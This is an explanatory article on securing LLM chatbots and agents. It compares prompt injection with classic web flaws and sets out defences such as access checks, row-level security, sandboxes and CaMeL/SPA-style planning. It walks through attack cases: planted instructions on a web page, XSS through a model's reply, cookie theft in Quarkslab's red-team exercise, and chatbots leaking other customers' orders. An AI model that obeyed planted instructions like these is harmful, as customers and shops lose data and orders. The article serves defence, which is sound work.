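Tests for the two kinds of attack also produce different results. One hostile file name is enough to prove that `read_manual` is faulty, and after the repair the shop can add that name to its automatic tests, where the attack should fail every time. A test for jailbreaks or misused tools produces only a success rate for one model and one set of prompts, and in the TicketOracle experiment that rate differed widely between models.

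### Old bugs by a new route

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian think the model is usually just a new route to a familiar flaw. They describe eight classes of web flaw that an attacker can reach this way. They base five on published cases and construct the other three, including SSRF, by analogy.

One published attack on the chat website of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a browser runs an attacker's script as if it were part of the website. The model decoded a string into HTML containing a script, and the chat page ran it, which could expose the user's login token. The fault was in the page, which treated the model's reply as part of its own code.

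Another case, which they take from Liu and colleagues' study of agents, involves a template engine. This is a program that builds pages from a text with gaps in it, and it also evaluates any expressions it finds in that text. The agent passed the model's reply to the engine as the template itself. Simplified, the faulty line and its repair are:

```python
engine = jinja2.Environment(autoescape=True)

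page = engine.from_string(reply).render()                         # before
page = engine.from_string("<p>{{ text }}</p>").render(text=reply) # after
```

In the second version, the developer writes the template in advance, and the model's reply is only inserted as a value. The template engine doesn't evaluate expressions inside values, so this is the same fix as a parameterised query, applied to a template engine instead of a database. An engineer who had never worked with language models could make it.

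PortSwigger, which treats MCP servers as web APIs open to any client, warns that a server may hide a tool from some users without preventing them from calling it. In this example, the repair is the two-line check in the second function:

```python
def list_tools(user):
    return [t for t in TOOLS.values() if user.is_staff or not t.staff_only]

def call_tool(user, name, arguments):
    tool = TOOLS[name]
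    if tool.staff_only and not user.is_staff:   # easy to forget
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return tool.run(**arguments)
```

A tester who works only through a chat window could easily miss this flaw, because the server never lists the staff tools for the customer's assistant. To find it by sending requests directly, the tester only has to guess a tool's name. PortSwigger's other example, also an ordinary access control mistake, is a server that accepts a session ID, which identifies a connection, as proof of who the user is.

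Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe one effect that is less common in older applications. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. In one of the scenarios they constructed, the forged request writes to an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. The model may read the planted note much later and act on it in an unrelated conversation. Fixing the CSRF flaw stops attackers from planting more notes this way but doesn't delete the existing ones, so someone also has to remove those from memory.

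### A prompt has no placeholder

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published the opposing argument. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that many people with web security experience assume the two problems are alike.

Attacks on the model alone resemble these chains. In David C's example, a recruiter's system prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. Data becomes an instruction, as it does in the carelessly written `look_up_order`.

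These chains differ from attacks on the model alone in what a developer can do to prevent them. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all three as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

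This argument rests on how models work, and David C words it cautiously. A future design might separate the two kinds of text. A low attack success rate in a test is weaker protection than it sounds, because an attacker can reword a prompt as often as the application allows. By contrast, rewording a value does not help an attacker get past a parameterised query.

David C therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". The programmers of the deputy in Hardy's story could have fixed it by giving it a way to keep the user's authority separate from its own. Developers can't fix a model this way and can only make successful attacks rarer and less harmful. David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

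SQL injection remains near the top of MITRE's ranking, and researchers keep finding it in tools for AI agents. A complete fix is available, but developers don't always use it. David C's post, which says the flaw is now rare in websites after a decade of breaches and better defaults, is therefore more optimistic than the record justifies. The post could still be right about websites, since MITRE's ranking doesn't measure the share of them affected.

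### Permission and intention

Both sides' advice implies that a developer has to assume an attacker can write any tool call, with any arguments. David C says the worst outcome of prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. PortSwigger advises treating those tools as public.

For a chained attack, this favours the first view. The repaired `read_manual` rejects the path to the payment settings even if the attacker has fooled the model. Ordinary secure coding also prevents much of the misuse of working tools, provided it includes access control. A visitor who types instructions into the chat is logged in as themselves, so `cancel_order` lets them cancel only their own orders.

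Ordinary secure coding doesn't stop the attack that uses the planted recipe page. The customer is logged in and owns the order, so the check on `customer_id` passes. That check confirms that the customer is allowed to cancel the order, but it can't confirm that they want to. The instruction came from the web page's author, and nothing in the tool call shows this.

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem in cross-site request forgery (CSRF), where a forged request also comes from the right browser with the right login. They usually defend against it by putting a secret value in the site's own pages. The browser prevents other sites from reading that value, so a malicious site can't include it in a forged request. In the shop's chat, the model receives the customer's question and the recipe page as one text, so it could add a secret to a request prompted by the page just as it could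 to one from the customer. The customer's confirmation has to bypass the model, for example through a button that the application shows the customer before it cancels anything.

David C quotes another approach from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. In the shop, the assistant would lose access to `cancel_order` once it had read the recipe page, because the page's author has no right to cancel orders. The customer would then have to cancel the mixer order somewhere else, which is inconvenient but safe.

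The first view is right about the bugs, but fixing them doesn't remove all the risk, as the second view holds. How much remains depends on the tools. An attacker can do very little with an assistant that only reads public manuals, but a great deal with one that reads e-mail from strangers and can send its own, even if every function is free of bugs.

### Langflow: attacks with and without a model

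Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, had flaws that an outsider could exploit without any model. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports on a bulletin about four of them that IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published on 28 October 2026:

| Flaw | Severity | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
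|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass the login |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few privileges | Have the built-in assistant generate or submit code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Read poorly protected credentials |

IBM describes one of the flaws as a way to run code without logging in, through the MCP tool listing. Any program can request that listing, not only an AI application. A public module for Metasploit, a toolkit for security testing, already uses the login bypass to start a session and list a server's tools, but it doesn't run commands on the server.

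The module's author tested it on a server with automatic login enabled. This setting, the default in version 1.12.8, logs every visitor in with full privileges, although it is only for development, according to a comment in the code. IBM hasn't said whether servers with the setting off are vulnerable.

The flaw in the built-in assistant is closer to a chained attack, because the attacker can use an AI feature to get commands onto the server. A company that blocks all outsiders could still be exposed to anyone with a low-privilege account. Version 1.13.0 fixes all four flaws and turns automatic login off by default. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day without the fixes, so an October release isn't necessarily safe.

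Attackers were already sending requests directly to Langflow servers before that bulletin. *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), from CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports, describes a path traversal flaw in the function that serves profile pictures. Before version 1.7.1, one request without a login could read any file that Langflow could open, including the key that signs its login tokens. Between 19 and 31 August 2026, CrowdSec saw matching requests from 275 IP addresses. That figure doesn't measure the number of attackers or successful thefts, since one person can use many addresses and some of the servers may have been patched.

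In the table of four attacks, the profile-picture flaw belongs in the last column, although its code contains the same kind of mistake as the careless `read_manual`. A company that tested only its model's resistance to manipulation would not have found the flaw. Upgrading removes it, but CrowdSec also tells users to replace the signing key, because an attacker who has copied the key can keep using it.

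### Quarkslab: from a chat reply to an administrator's account

Attacks on the Langflow flaws that needed no account did not involve a model. Quarkslab, a French security company, carried out an attack that began with a model and ended in an administrator's browser. A customer had hired it for a red-team exercise, a simulated attack on a live system. To protect the customer, Quarkslab described the attack in 2026 using a copy it had built, presented as a fictional medical assistant for patients and doctors.

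The testers started with an ordinary patient's account. The application set no limit on prompts, so they sent the chatbot a large number of prepared ones. They noticed that the page displayed images the model had been told to include. A browser fetches an image automatically, and the image's address can carry data, so a reply could make the browser send a summary of a patient's records to an attacker's server as part of an image address.

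They then got the model to include HTML with a script in its reply, and the page ran it. In the shop's chat window, the same fault and its repair would be one line each:

```js
bubble.innerHTML = reply;     // before: the browser treats the reply as part of the page
bubble.textContent = reply;   // after: the browser shows the reply as plain text
```

So far the testers could attack only themselves, because the script ran in their own conversation. Three other weaknesses turned it into an attack on other people:

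- The cookie that kept users logged in lacked the `HttpOnly` setting, which would have stopped scripts from reading it.
- The site had no proper content security policy, a list of what a page may load or run.
- Each conversation had a predictable address, and the server showed it to any logged-in user who asked.

The testers could now send an administrator a link to their conversation. When the administrator opened it, the script copied the login cookie to the testers' server, and they took over the account.

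The server's missing check is easy to add:

```python
chat = db.execute(
    "SELECT body FROM chats WHERE chat_id = ? AND user_id = ?",
    (chat_id, session_user_id)).fetchone()
```

Restricting access to the conversation would keep other patients out. But Quarkslab mentions administrators who review flagged conversations, and a site with such reviewers has to let them in. The script would still run in the browser of an administrator, the person with the most authority. This is a good reason to put checking and encoding the model's replies first, as Quarkslab does.

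Strictly speaking, this wasn't a chained attack, because the testers didn't need the model to call a tool. The model put the attacker's text where the page would treat it as code, but the authority came from the administrator's login. The fixes are all standard web security, which supports Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's view.

The customer's model was no longer available, so Quarkslab used a custom one that reproduced the original behaviour. The reproduction is therefore weak evidence of how readily today's models would cooperate. A stricter model might have refused to repeat the script, but the page would have been just as unsafe.

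### Two OWASP categories

OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models has separate entries for improper output handling (using a model's output unsafely) and excessive agency (giving a model too much power). OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. Invicti, which sells web security testing, reports in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that prompt injection is still first, excessive agency has risen from sixth to third, and improper output handling has fallen from fifth to tenth.

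OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the previous edition, defines that risk as too little checking of a model's output before it goes to other components. The definition fits chained attacks and the first flaw in Quarkslab's exercise. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry also covers programs that automatically fetch resources named in a model's output. Such fetching is how the image addresses could have leaked medical data.

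OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The category applies whatever caused the model's error, even if no attacker was involved. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should read one user's documents but connects through an account with access to everyone's. The shared database accounts that Wang and colleagues found behind data agents have the same problem.

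Many of the earlier attacks involve both risks, and each needs its own repair:

| Case | Improper output handling | Excessive agency |
|---|---|---|
| PortSwigger's newsletter tool | A shell interprets the address | The process can delete a user's files |
| PortSwigger's Debug SQL API | None, since the tool is meant to run any SQL | A public chatbot can call it |
| aws-mcp-server | The shell runs a second command after a semicolon | The process can use the developer's cloud keys |
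| The shop's `cancel_order` | None | The model can cancel without the customer's confirmation |
| Quarkslab's medical assistant | The page runs HTML from the reply | None needed for the attack |

The third relevant entry, prompt injection, describes how the attacker first gains influence. Langflow's missing login fits none of the three, because the attacker doesn't need a model's output.

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match the 2025 entries to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. They link excessive agency to missing authorisation and missing login checks, which gives a developer something specific to look for in the code. They also place prompt injection beside SQL injection and cross-site scripting, the comparison David C warns against, though they include the catalogue's separate entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. A team that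 files every case under SQL injection may close the report once it has added placeholders to the query, even if the model can still misuse the tool.

The new ranking partly reflects how OWASP compiled it. A vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and a set of 7,714 recorded incidents counted for the rest. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had used only the incidents, and that OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts to defend against it. The records may also undercount prompt injection. The public catalogue lists the flaw in aws-mcp-server as command injection, although Snyk's demonstration reached it through a planted prompt.

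The ranking also isn't a sensible order for fixing flaws in a particular application. Improper output handling is now last on the list, but in Quarkslab's exercise it led to an administrator's account, and fixing it in the shop's chat window would take a one-line change.

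## Defences that still work when the model is deceived

In November 2025, Sumit Shah published an account of a chatbot that gave him other customers' order details. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell it, the chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function, which fetched the order without checking whether the visitor had logged in or had placed it. Shah first got a customer's e-mail address, and by asking further questions he got delivery addresses, then the shipping details of several orders at once.

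Every tool call in this attack was well formed. The order numbers consisted of `ABC` and six digits, as the lookup function expected, so a format check would have accepted them. A parameterised query would not have helped, because the input contained no SQL. The flaw is that the program uses an identifier from outside to find a record without checking whether the person asking may see it. Web developers call this an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

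A six-digit order number has a million possible values. The chatbot had no limit on requests, so an attacker trying one a second would test them all in under 12 days. The blogger koadt, who demonstrates web flaws on a practice shop, recommends random identifiers because they are hard to guess, but points out that they don't replace the missing check.

Tenable (2026), a security company, reported a similar flaw in a Yuma AI chatbot that several online shops use. Visitors could obtain other customers' purchases and shipping addresses without logging in. Tenable's advisory lists no solution. A shop with this chatbot should ask Yuma AI whether it has since fixed the flaw and, if not, disconnect the chatbot from order data.

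Many shops let people buy without an account, so there is no login to check an order against. The application can instead send a one-time link to the e-mail address on the order and show the details only to someone who opens the link.

### Acting with the user's authority

Both chatbots answered visitors using the application's permissions, which covered every order. A tool should instead use the permissions of the person it is acting for. In the kitchen shop, `look_up_order` does this if its query includes the customer's ID from the login session. koadt's version returns "not found" for someone else's order, so an attacker doesn't learn that the order exists.

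The server has to take the user's identity from somewhere the attacker can't edit. Praetorian's *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter* describes an internal assistant that summarised other users' conversations when testers changed a user identifier. The assistant declined direct requests for conversation histories, but rewording the requests worked. If the server had taken the identity from the login, the reworded requests would have returned only the testers' own history.

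When the orders are in a separate service, the application also has to tell that service who the customer is. It can do so with a delegated credential, a signed token that lets a program act for one user within set limits. The token's contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-118",
  "aud": "orders-service",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The token's `sub` field identifies the customer, `aud` names the service that may accept the token, `scope` lists the permitted operations and `exp` sets the expiry time. The application attaches the token to the request without showing it to the model. The orders service checks the signature and the four fields, then restricts its query to the customer in `sub`. A deceived model can still request any order number, but the service will return only that customer's orders.

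The scope alone would not be enough, because `orders:read` doesn't specify whose orders. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake. It also forbids an MCP server from passing a user's token unchanged to another service. That service might trust the token without checking it, and its logs could attribute the request to the wrong program. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every server that receives a token to confirm that the token is meant for that server.

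Older servers may do none of this. The protocol had no authorisation framework when it launched in November 2024, according to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026). It gained one in March 2025 and added rules that June to tie tokens to particular servers. Authorisation is still optional, and many servers have no login at all, as the US National Security Agency notes in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

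Even the user's own permissions can be broader than a task needs. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, where users granted tools access to all their repositories, public and private. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private files into a public repository with the user's own permissions. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk reading permissions and requesting others when an operation first needs them, though users will see more permission requests.

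Some companies put a gateway in front of their MCP servers to check tokens in one place. This is more consistent than relying on each server's developer to check them, but a gateway has no record of who placed order K-20418, so the orders service should still check ownership.

### Row-level security in the orders table

An ownership condition in `look_up_order` protects only that function. A colleague who writes a refund tool next month may forget it. With row-level security, the database itself adds the condition to every query on a table. In PostgreSQL, the shop could set it up like this:

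```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_assistant LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, due)
  ON orders TO shop_assistant;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO shop_assistant
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The first two statements create a database account for the assistant that can read four columns of the orders table and change nothing. The policy then hides every row whose customer number differs from a setting called `app.customer_id`. The application fills in that setting before it runs the query:

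```python
def look_up_order(order_id, customer_id):   # customer_id comes from the login session
    with db.transaction():
        db.execute("SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', ?, true)",
                   (str(customer_id),))
        return db.execute(
            "SELECT status, due FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?",
            (order_id,)).fetchall()
```

Suppose the table contains three orders:

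| order_id | customer_id | status |
|---|---|---|
| K-20417 | 118 | shipped |
| K-20418 | 204 | paid |
| K-20419 | 118 | delivered |

Customer 118 asks about K-20418. The lookup query has no ownership condition, but the database hides that order's row and returns nothing. Even a query for every order number would return only K-20417 and K-20419.

`true` makes the setting expire when the transaction ends. Without it, a shared connection could carry customer 118's number into someone else's request, much as Datadog's one-millisecond timeout carried over between users of the Postgres server.

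This version is reliable only if the developer writes the SQL. Any database account can change a setting such as `app.customer_id`, so an attacker who can inject SQL, or get a model to write it, may be able to switch to another customer. LangShield avoids this problem by writing the customer's number into the query. A developer can also give each user a separate database account and have the policy check the account name, which is practical for 50 analysts with a data agent but hardly practical for a shop with a million customers.

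PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner and the database's administrators from these policies, so the assistant must not connect as either. Row-level security also prevents the assistant from answering useful questions that involve other customers' orders, such as how often people return a certain kettle. The shop would need a separate tool that answers those from totals prepared in advance.

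### Narrow tools and restricted accounts

Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes how one of the company's testers got sensitive customer data from a client's public chatbot without deceiving it. All the tester's attempts to get past the chatbot's limits had failed. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries in the table, and the tester accepted. A prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect. The client took the system offline that day.

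A tool that accepts only an order number can't return the first 100 customers. If its developer fails to anticipate a useful question, a customer has to phone the shop. That is less serious than failing to anticipate a harmful query to a general query tool, which may lead to a data breach.

Narrow tools should also return only the data the task needs. The status and due date are enough to answer a question about a late parcel. If the lookup function in Shah's case had returned only those two fields, the missing ownership check would have exposed delivery dates rather than home addresses.

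Replacing a file name or URL with an identifier, as in the repairs for `read_manual` and TicketOracle's tool, helps prevent path traversal and SSRF. But the code behind the tool still has to be secure. The carelessly written `look_up_order` took only an order number, and an attacker could put SQL in it.

The NSA recommends checking each argument against a defined format and an expected range. A rule that order numbers consist of `K-` and five digits would have stopped that injection, but it would not have stopped a request for someone else's order.

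The `shop_assistant` account's few permissions limit the damage if the code still has an SQL injection flaw. They don't limit attacks through files, shell commands or network requests. The main drawback is maintenance, because each new feature may need another permission, and a developer in a hurry may be tempted to grant access to everything.

### Sandboxes and network rules

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on the computer it runs on. The NSA advises isolating each tool's process with the operating system's own features, such as AppContainers on Windows or SELinux on Linux. Containers are another option. If the shop packaged `read_manual` as a small program of its own, it could start it like this:

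```bash
docker run --rm -i --network none --read-only --user 1000 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/manuals,dst=/srv/manuals,readonly \
  manual-reader
```

The container has no network, runs without administrator rights and can read only one of the shop's folders. If the function still has its path traversal flaw, `../config/payments.ini` points to a folder that doesn't exist inside the container. A command injected into a tool in such a container could read the manuals but not change them or send anything out directly.

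Sandboxing is therefore most useful against path traversal and command injection. It does little about SQL injection, because the database is outside the container and still accepts the tool's queries. It also works less well for tools that need a lot of access, such as aws-mcp-server with its cloud credentials. Willison (2026) discusses the same problem with coding agents, and advises running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping SSH keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

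Egress rules control which outside addresses a program may contact. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking everything by default and permitting only the destinations a tool needs. In TicketOracle, the tool needed only the concert service, so a strict rule would not have limited what customers could do.

A rule like this contains SSRF even if the tool's address validation misses an unusual spelling of an IP address. It also makes it harder for an attacker to send out files or keys stolen through another flaw. Companies often enforce these rules with a proxy, a separate program that all outgoing requests must pass through. The NSA suggests Squid or tinyproxy, and the Model Context Protocol guidance mentions Smokescreen, which blocks internal destinations.

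Requests to 127.0.0.1 never leave the computer, so a proxy on another machine won't receive them. In a container with its own network, that address refers to the container itself, so a tool there can't use it to reach an administration program on the host.

The shop's `fetch_page` is harder to restrict because customers may paste a link to any public website. The proxy can block requests to the stockroom system, but it has to allow public websites, including the attacker's. A deceived model could put a customer's order details into an address on the attacker's site and have the tool request it. To stop this, the shop has to either restrict the tool to known recipe sites, which makes it less useful, or disable it in conversations that contain private data.

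### Planning before the model reads untrusted text

None of these measures stops the instruction planted on the recipe page from cancelling the mixer order, because the customer is allowed to cancel it. To tell whether the customer or the page prompted a call, the system has to track where instructions and values came from.

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published a design for this called CaMeL in 2025. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and turns it into a program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but it can't call tools or change the program. When the customer asks whether the mixer can handle a recipe, the program might look like this:

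```python
page = fetch_page(link)
needed = quarantined_model("Motor power needed, in watts", page)
mixer = get_product("mixer-500")
reply(mixer["watts"] >= needed)
```

The program contains no call to `cancel_order`, and the text of the page can't add one. The page can still give a false wattage, and the customer then gets a wrong answer. A false account number for a payment would matter more. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, then checks this record against each tool's policy.

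SPA, which Girrens and Wang developed at the University of South Florida, also plans before it reads anything. Its plan is a list of steps in a restricted format, which ordinary code checks in full before any tool runs. Each value has a confidentiality level *c* and a trust level *i*. If the levels form a simple ranking, a value made from two others gets the higher confidentiality and the lower trust:

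(*c*₁, *i*₁) combined with (*c*₂, *i*₂) gives (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

A tool may receive the value only if *c* is no higher than the tool's limit and *i* is no lower than its minimum.

Suppose the shop gives web pages a trust level of 0 and a customer's own request a level of 2, and `cancel_order` requires 2. If a plan takes the order number from a web page, the combined trust level is 0 and SPA rejects the plan. Having the quarantined model summarise the page first doesn't raise the level. SPA also rejects a plan that checks the page for a product recall and cancels the order if it finds one, because the page's content would then determine whether the order is cancelled.

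After a rejection, SPA ends the request without trying another plan, so it can't keep revising an unsafe plan until one passes. If it stores a result for a later request, it keeps the levels with the result and shows the planner only a description.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. In 949 attack runs, they planted instructions in tool results, assuming an attacker who knew which tools each task required. They also split the tasks into several requests to test stored results:

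| Test | Checks on levels | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests per task | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests per task | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Planning first stopped almost every attack. With the checks off and one request per task, only four attacks succeeded, all in banking. The checks stopped those four, but the agent then completed little more than half as many tasks. SPA rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used untrusted tool output in a sensitive call. Users often want the agent to do this, for example when they ask it to pay an invoice using the account number printed on the invoice.

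The benchmark hardly tests the main purpose of the checks, which is to catch a wrong planted value when the actions are right. Its planted instructions mostly call for extra actions, which a fixed plan already excludes, so these results make the checks look less worthwhile than they may be. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the attack is a weak test of planted text that takes effect in a later request. The 0.2% in the last row is about two runs, and they mention two in which AgentDojo recorded a success although SPA had rejected the plan. These are probably scoring errors.

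All the configurations planned first, so the figures don't show how many attacks the underlying model, GPT-5.4 nano, would have resisted without SPA. A larger model might write better plans, but it could not complete a task that the policy forbids.

An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, which the planner normally reads. SPA's stricter mode hides these descriptions, but it completed only 14.1% of tasks even with the checks off. In about three-quarters of runs, it could not match the planned steps to the installed tools.

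Neither CaMeL nor SPA repairs a faulty tool. SPA treats the user's own request as fully trusted, so if a visitor types `../config/payments.ini`, the faulty `read_manual` opens the file. Planted text can also reach a faulty tool through a permitted call. For example, if the shop's product search accepts words from web pages and has an SQL injection flaw, the plan passes every check and the injection still works.

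### Controlling which rows reach the model

A database can do part of this tracking itself. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow control, which takes into account the rows that contributed to each result. Ordinary permissions determine who may read a table, while data flow rules can also restrict how a query combines its rows. In FlowGuard, their experimental policy language, the shop could keep unchecked product reviews away from its assistant with a short rule:

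```text
POLICY OVER reviews
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

Each review has a column called `sanitized`, which is false until the review passes a check. FlowGuard rewrites any query on the table to drop results, including averages and other summaries, that depend on an unchecked review. The drawback is that the assistant can't use a new review until it passes the check.

The protection depends on how reliable the check is. If the check looks for suspicious phrases, an attacker can reword the instruction. An attacker with SQL injection might also set `sanitized` to true directly, as the attacker in Trend Micro's example marked a support ticket as open.

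Another FlowGuard rule prevents members of the public from seeing results based on fewer than three people. It would not stop the subtraction in Wang and colleagues' tax example, because both totals the attacker asks for include plenty of people. Summers and colleagues include rules that cover a series of queries in their list of unsolved problems.

The FlowGuard experiment measured speed on queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, with a rule that dropped results based on fewer than 1,500 rows. FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries, while two methods that recorded the origin of every result added at least ten times as much. This suggests that such rules can be fast enough for a company to use. The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show how well the rules would stop a deceived model.

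### Prompt rules, detectors and human approval

Measures that depend on the model's or a person's judgement are worth adding, but only as a supplement to defences that don't. A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to add. TicketOracle's prompt allow-list stopped the direct attacks, but a planted review got past it on one model.

Detectors often fail against adaptive attackers because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Many general-purpose detectors also don't look for the flaws behind the tools. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reviewed the checks available in Guardrails AI, a popular safety framework, and found that most did not apply directly to their attacks, except for a check on SQL.

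A detector can even obstruct the response to an attack. Willison discusses a case where Claude noticed malware running and tried to stop it. The classifier screening the agent's commands had allowed the command that started the malware, but it blocked the one that would have stopped the malware.

Human approval can protect a customer from planted text, but not the shop from a malicious visitor, who would be the one clicking "yes". It also works only if people read what they are approving. Summers and colleagues warn that asking about every action leads to fatigue, and that there may not be enough people qualified to judge the requests. The shop should therefore ask only before actions that are rare or hard to undo, such as cancelling an order.

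When an application asks the user to approve a tool call, it should build the question from the call itself, since a deceived model could describe the action misleadingly. For one-click installation of a local server, the Model Context Protocol guidance requires applications to show the exact command without shortening it. The same rule would be sensible for tool calls, because in Snyk's demonstration the harmful part came at the end of a command that began normally.

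An approval can also become outdated. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server displayed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The aim was to get WhatsApp messages through another, trusted server. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends storing approved tool definitions in a registry so that a company can detect later changes.

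A log of tool calls can also reveal an attack that is still in preparation. The NSA recommends recording each call's arguments and the identities involved. David C suggests watching for failed calls in particular, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right. With an ownership check in place, an attacker trying a million order numbers would get almost nothing but "not found" results. The shop could block further lookups after ten failures in an hour, a limit that a customer mistyping a number would rarely reach.
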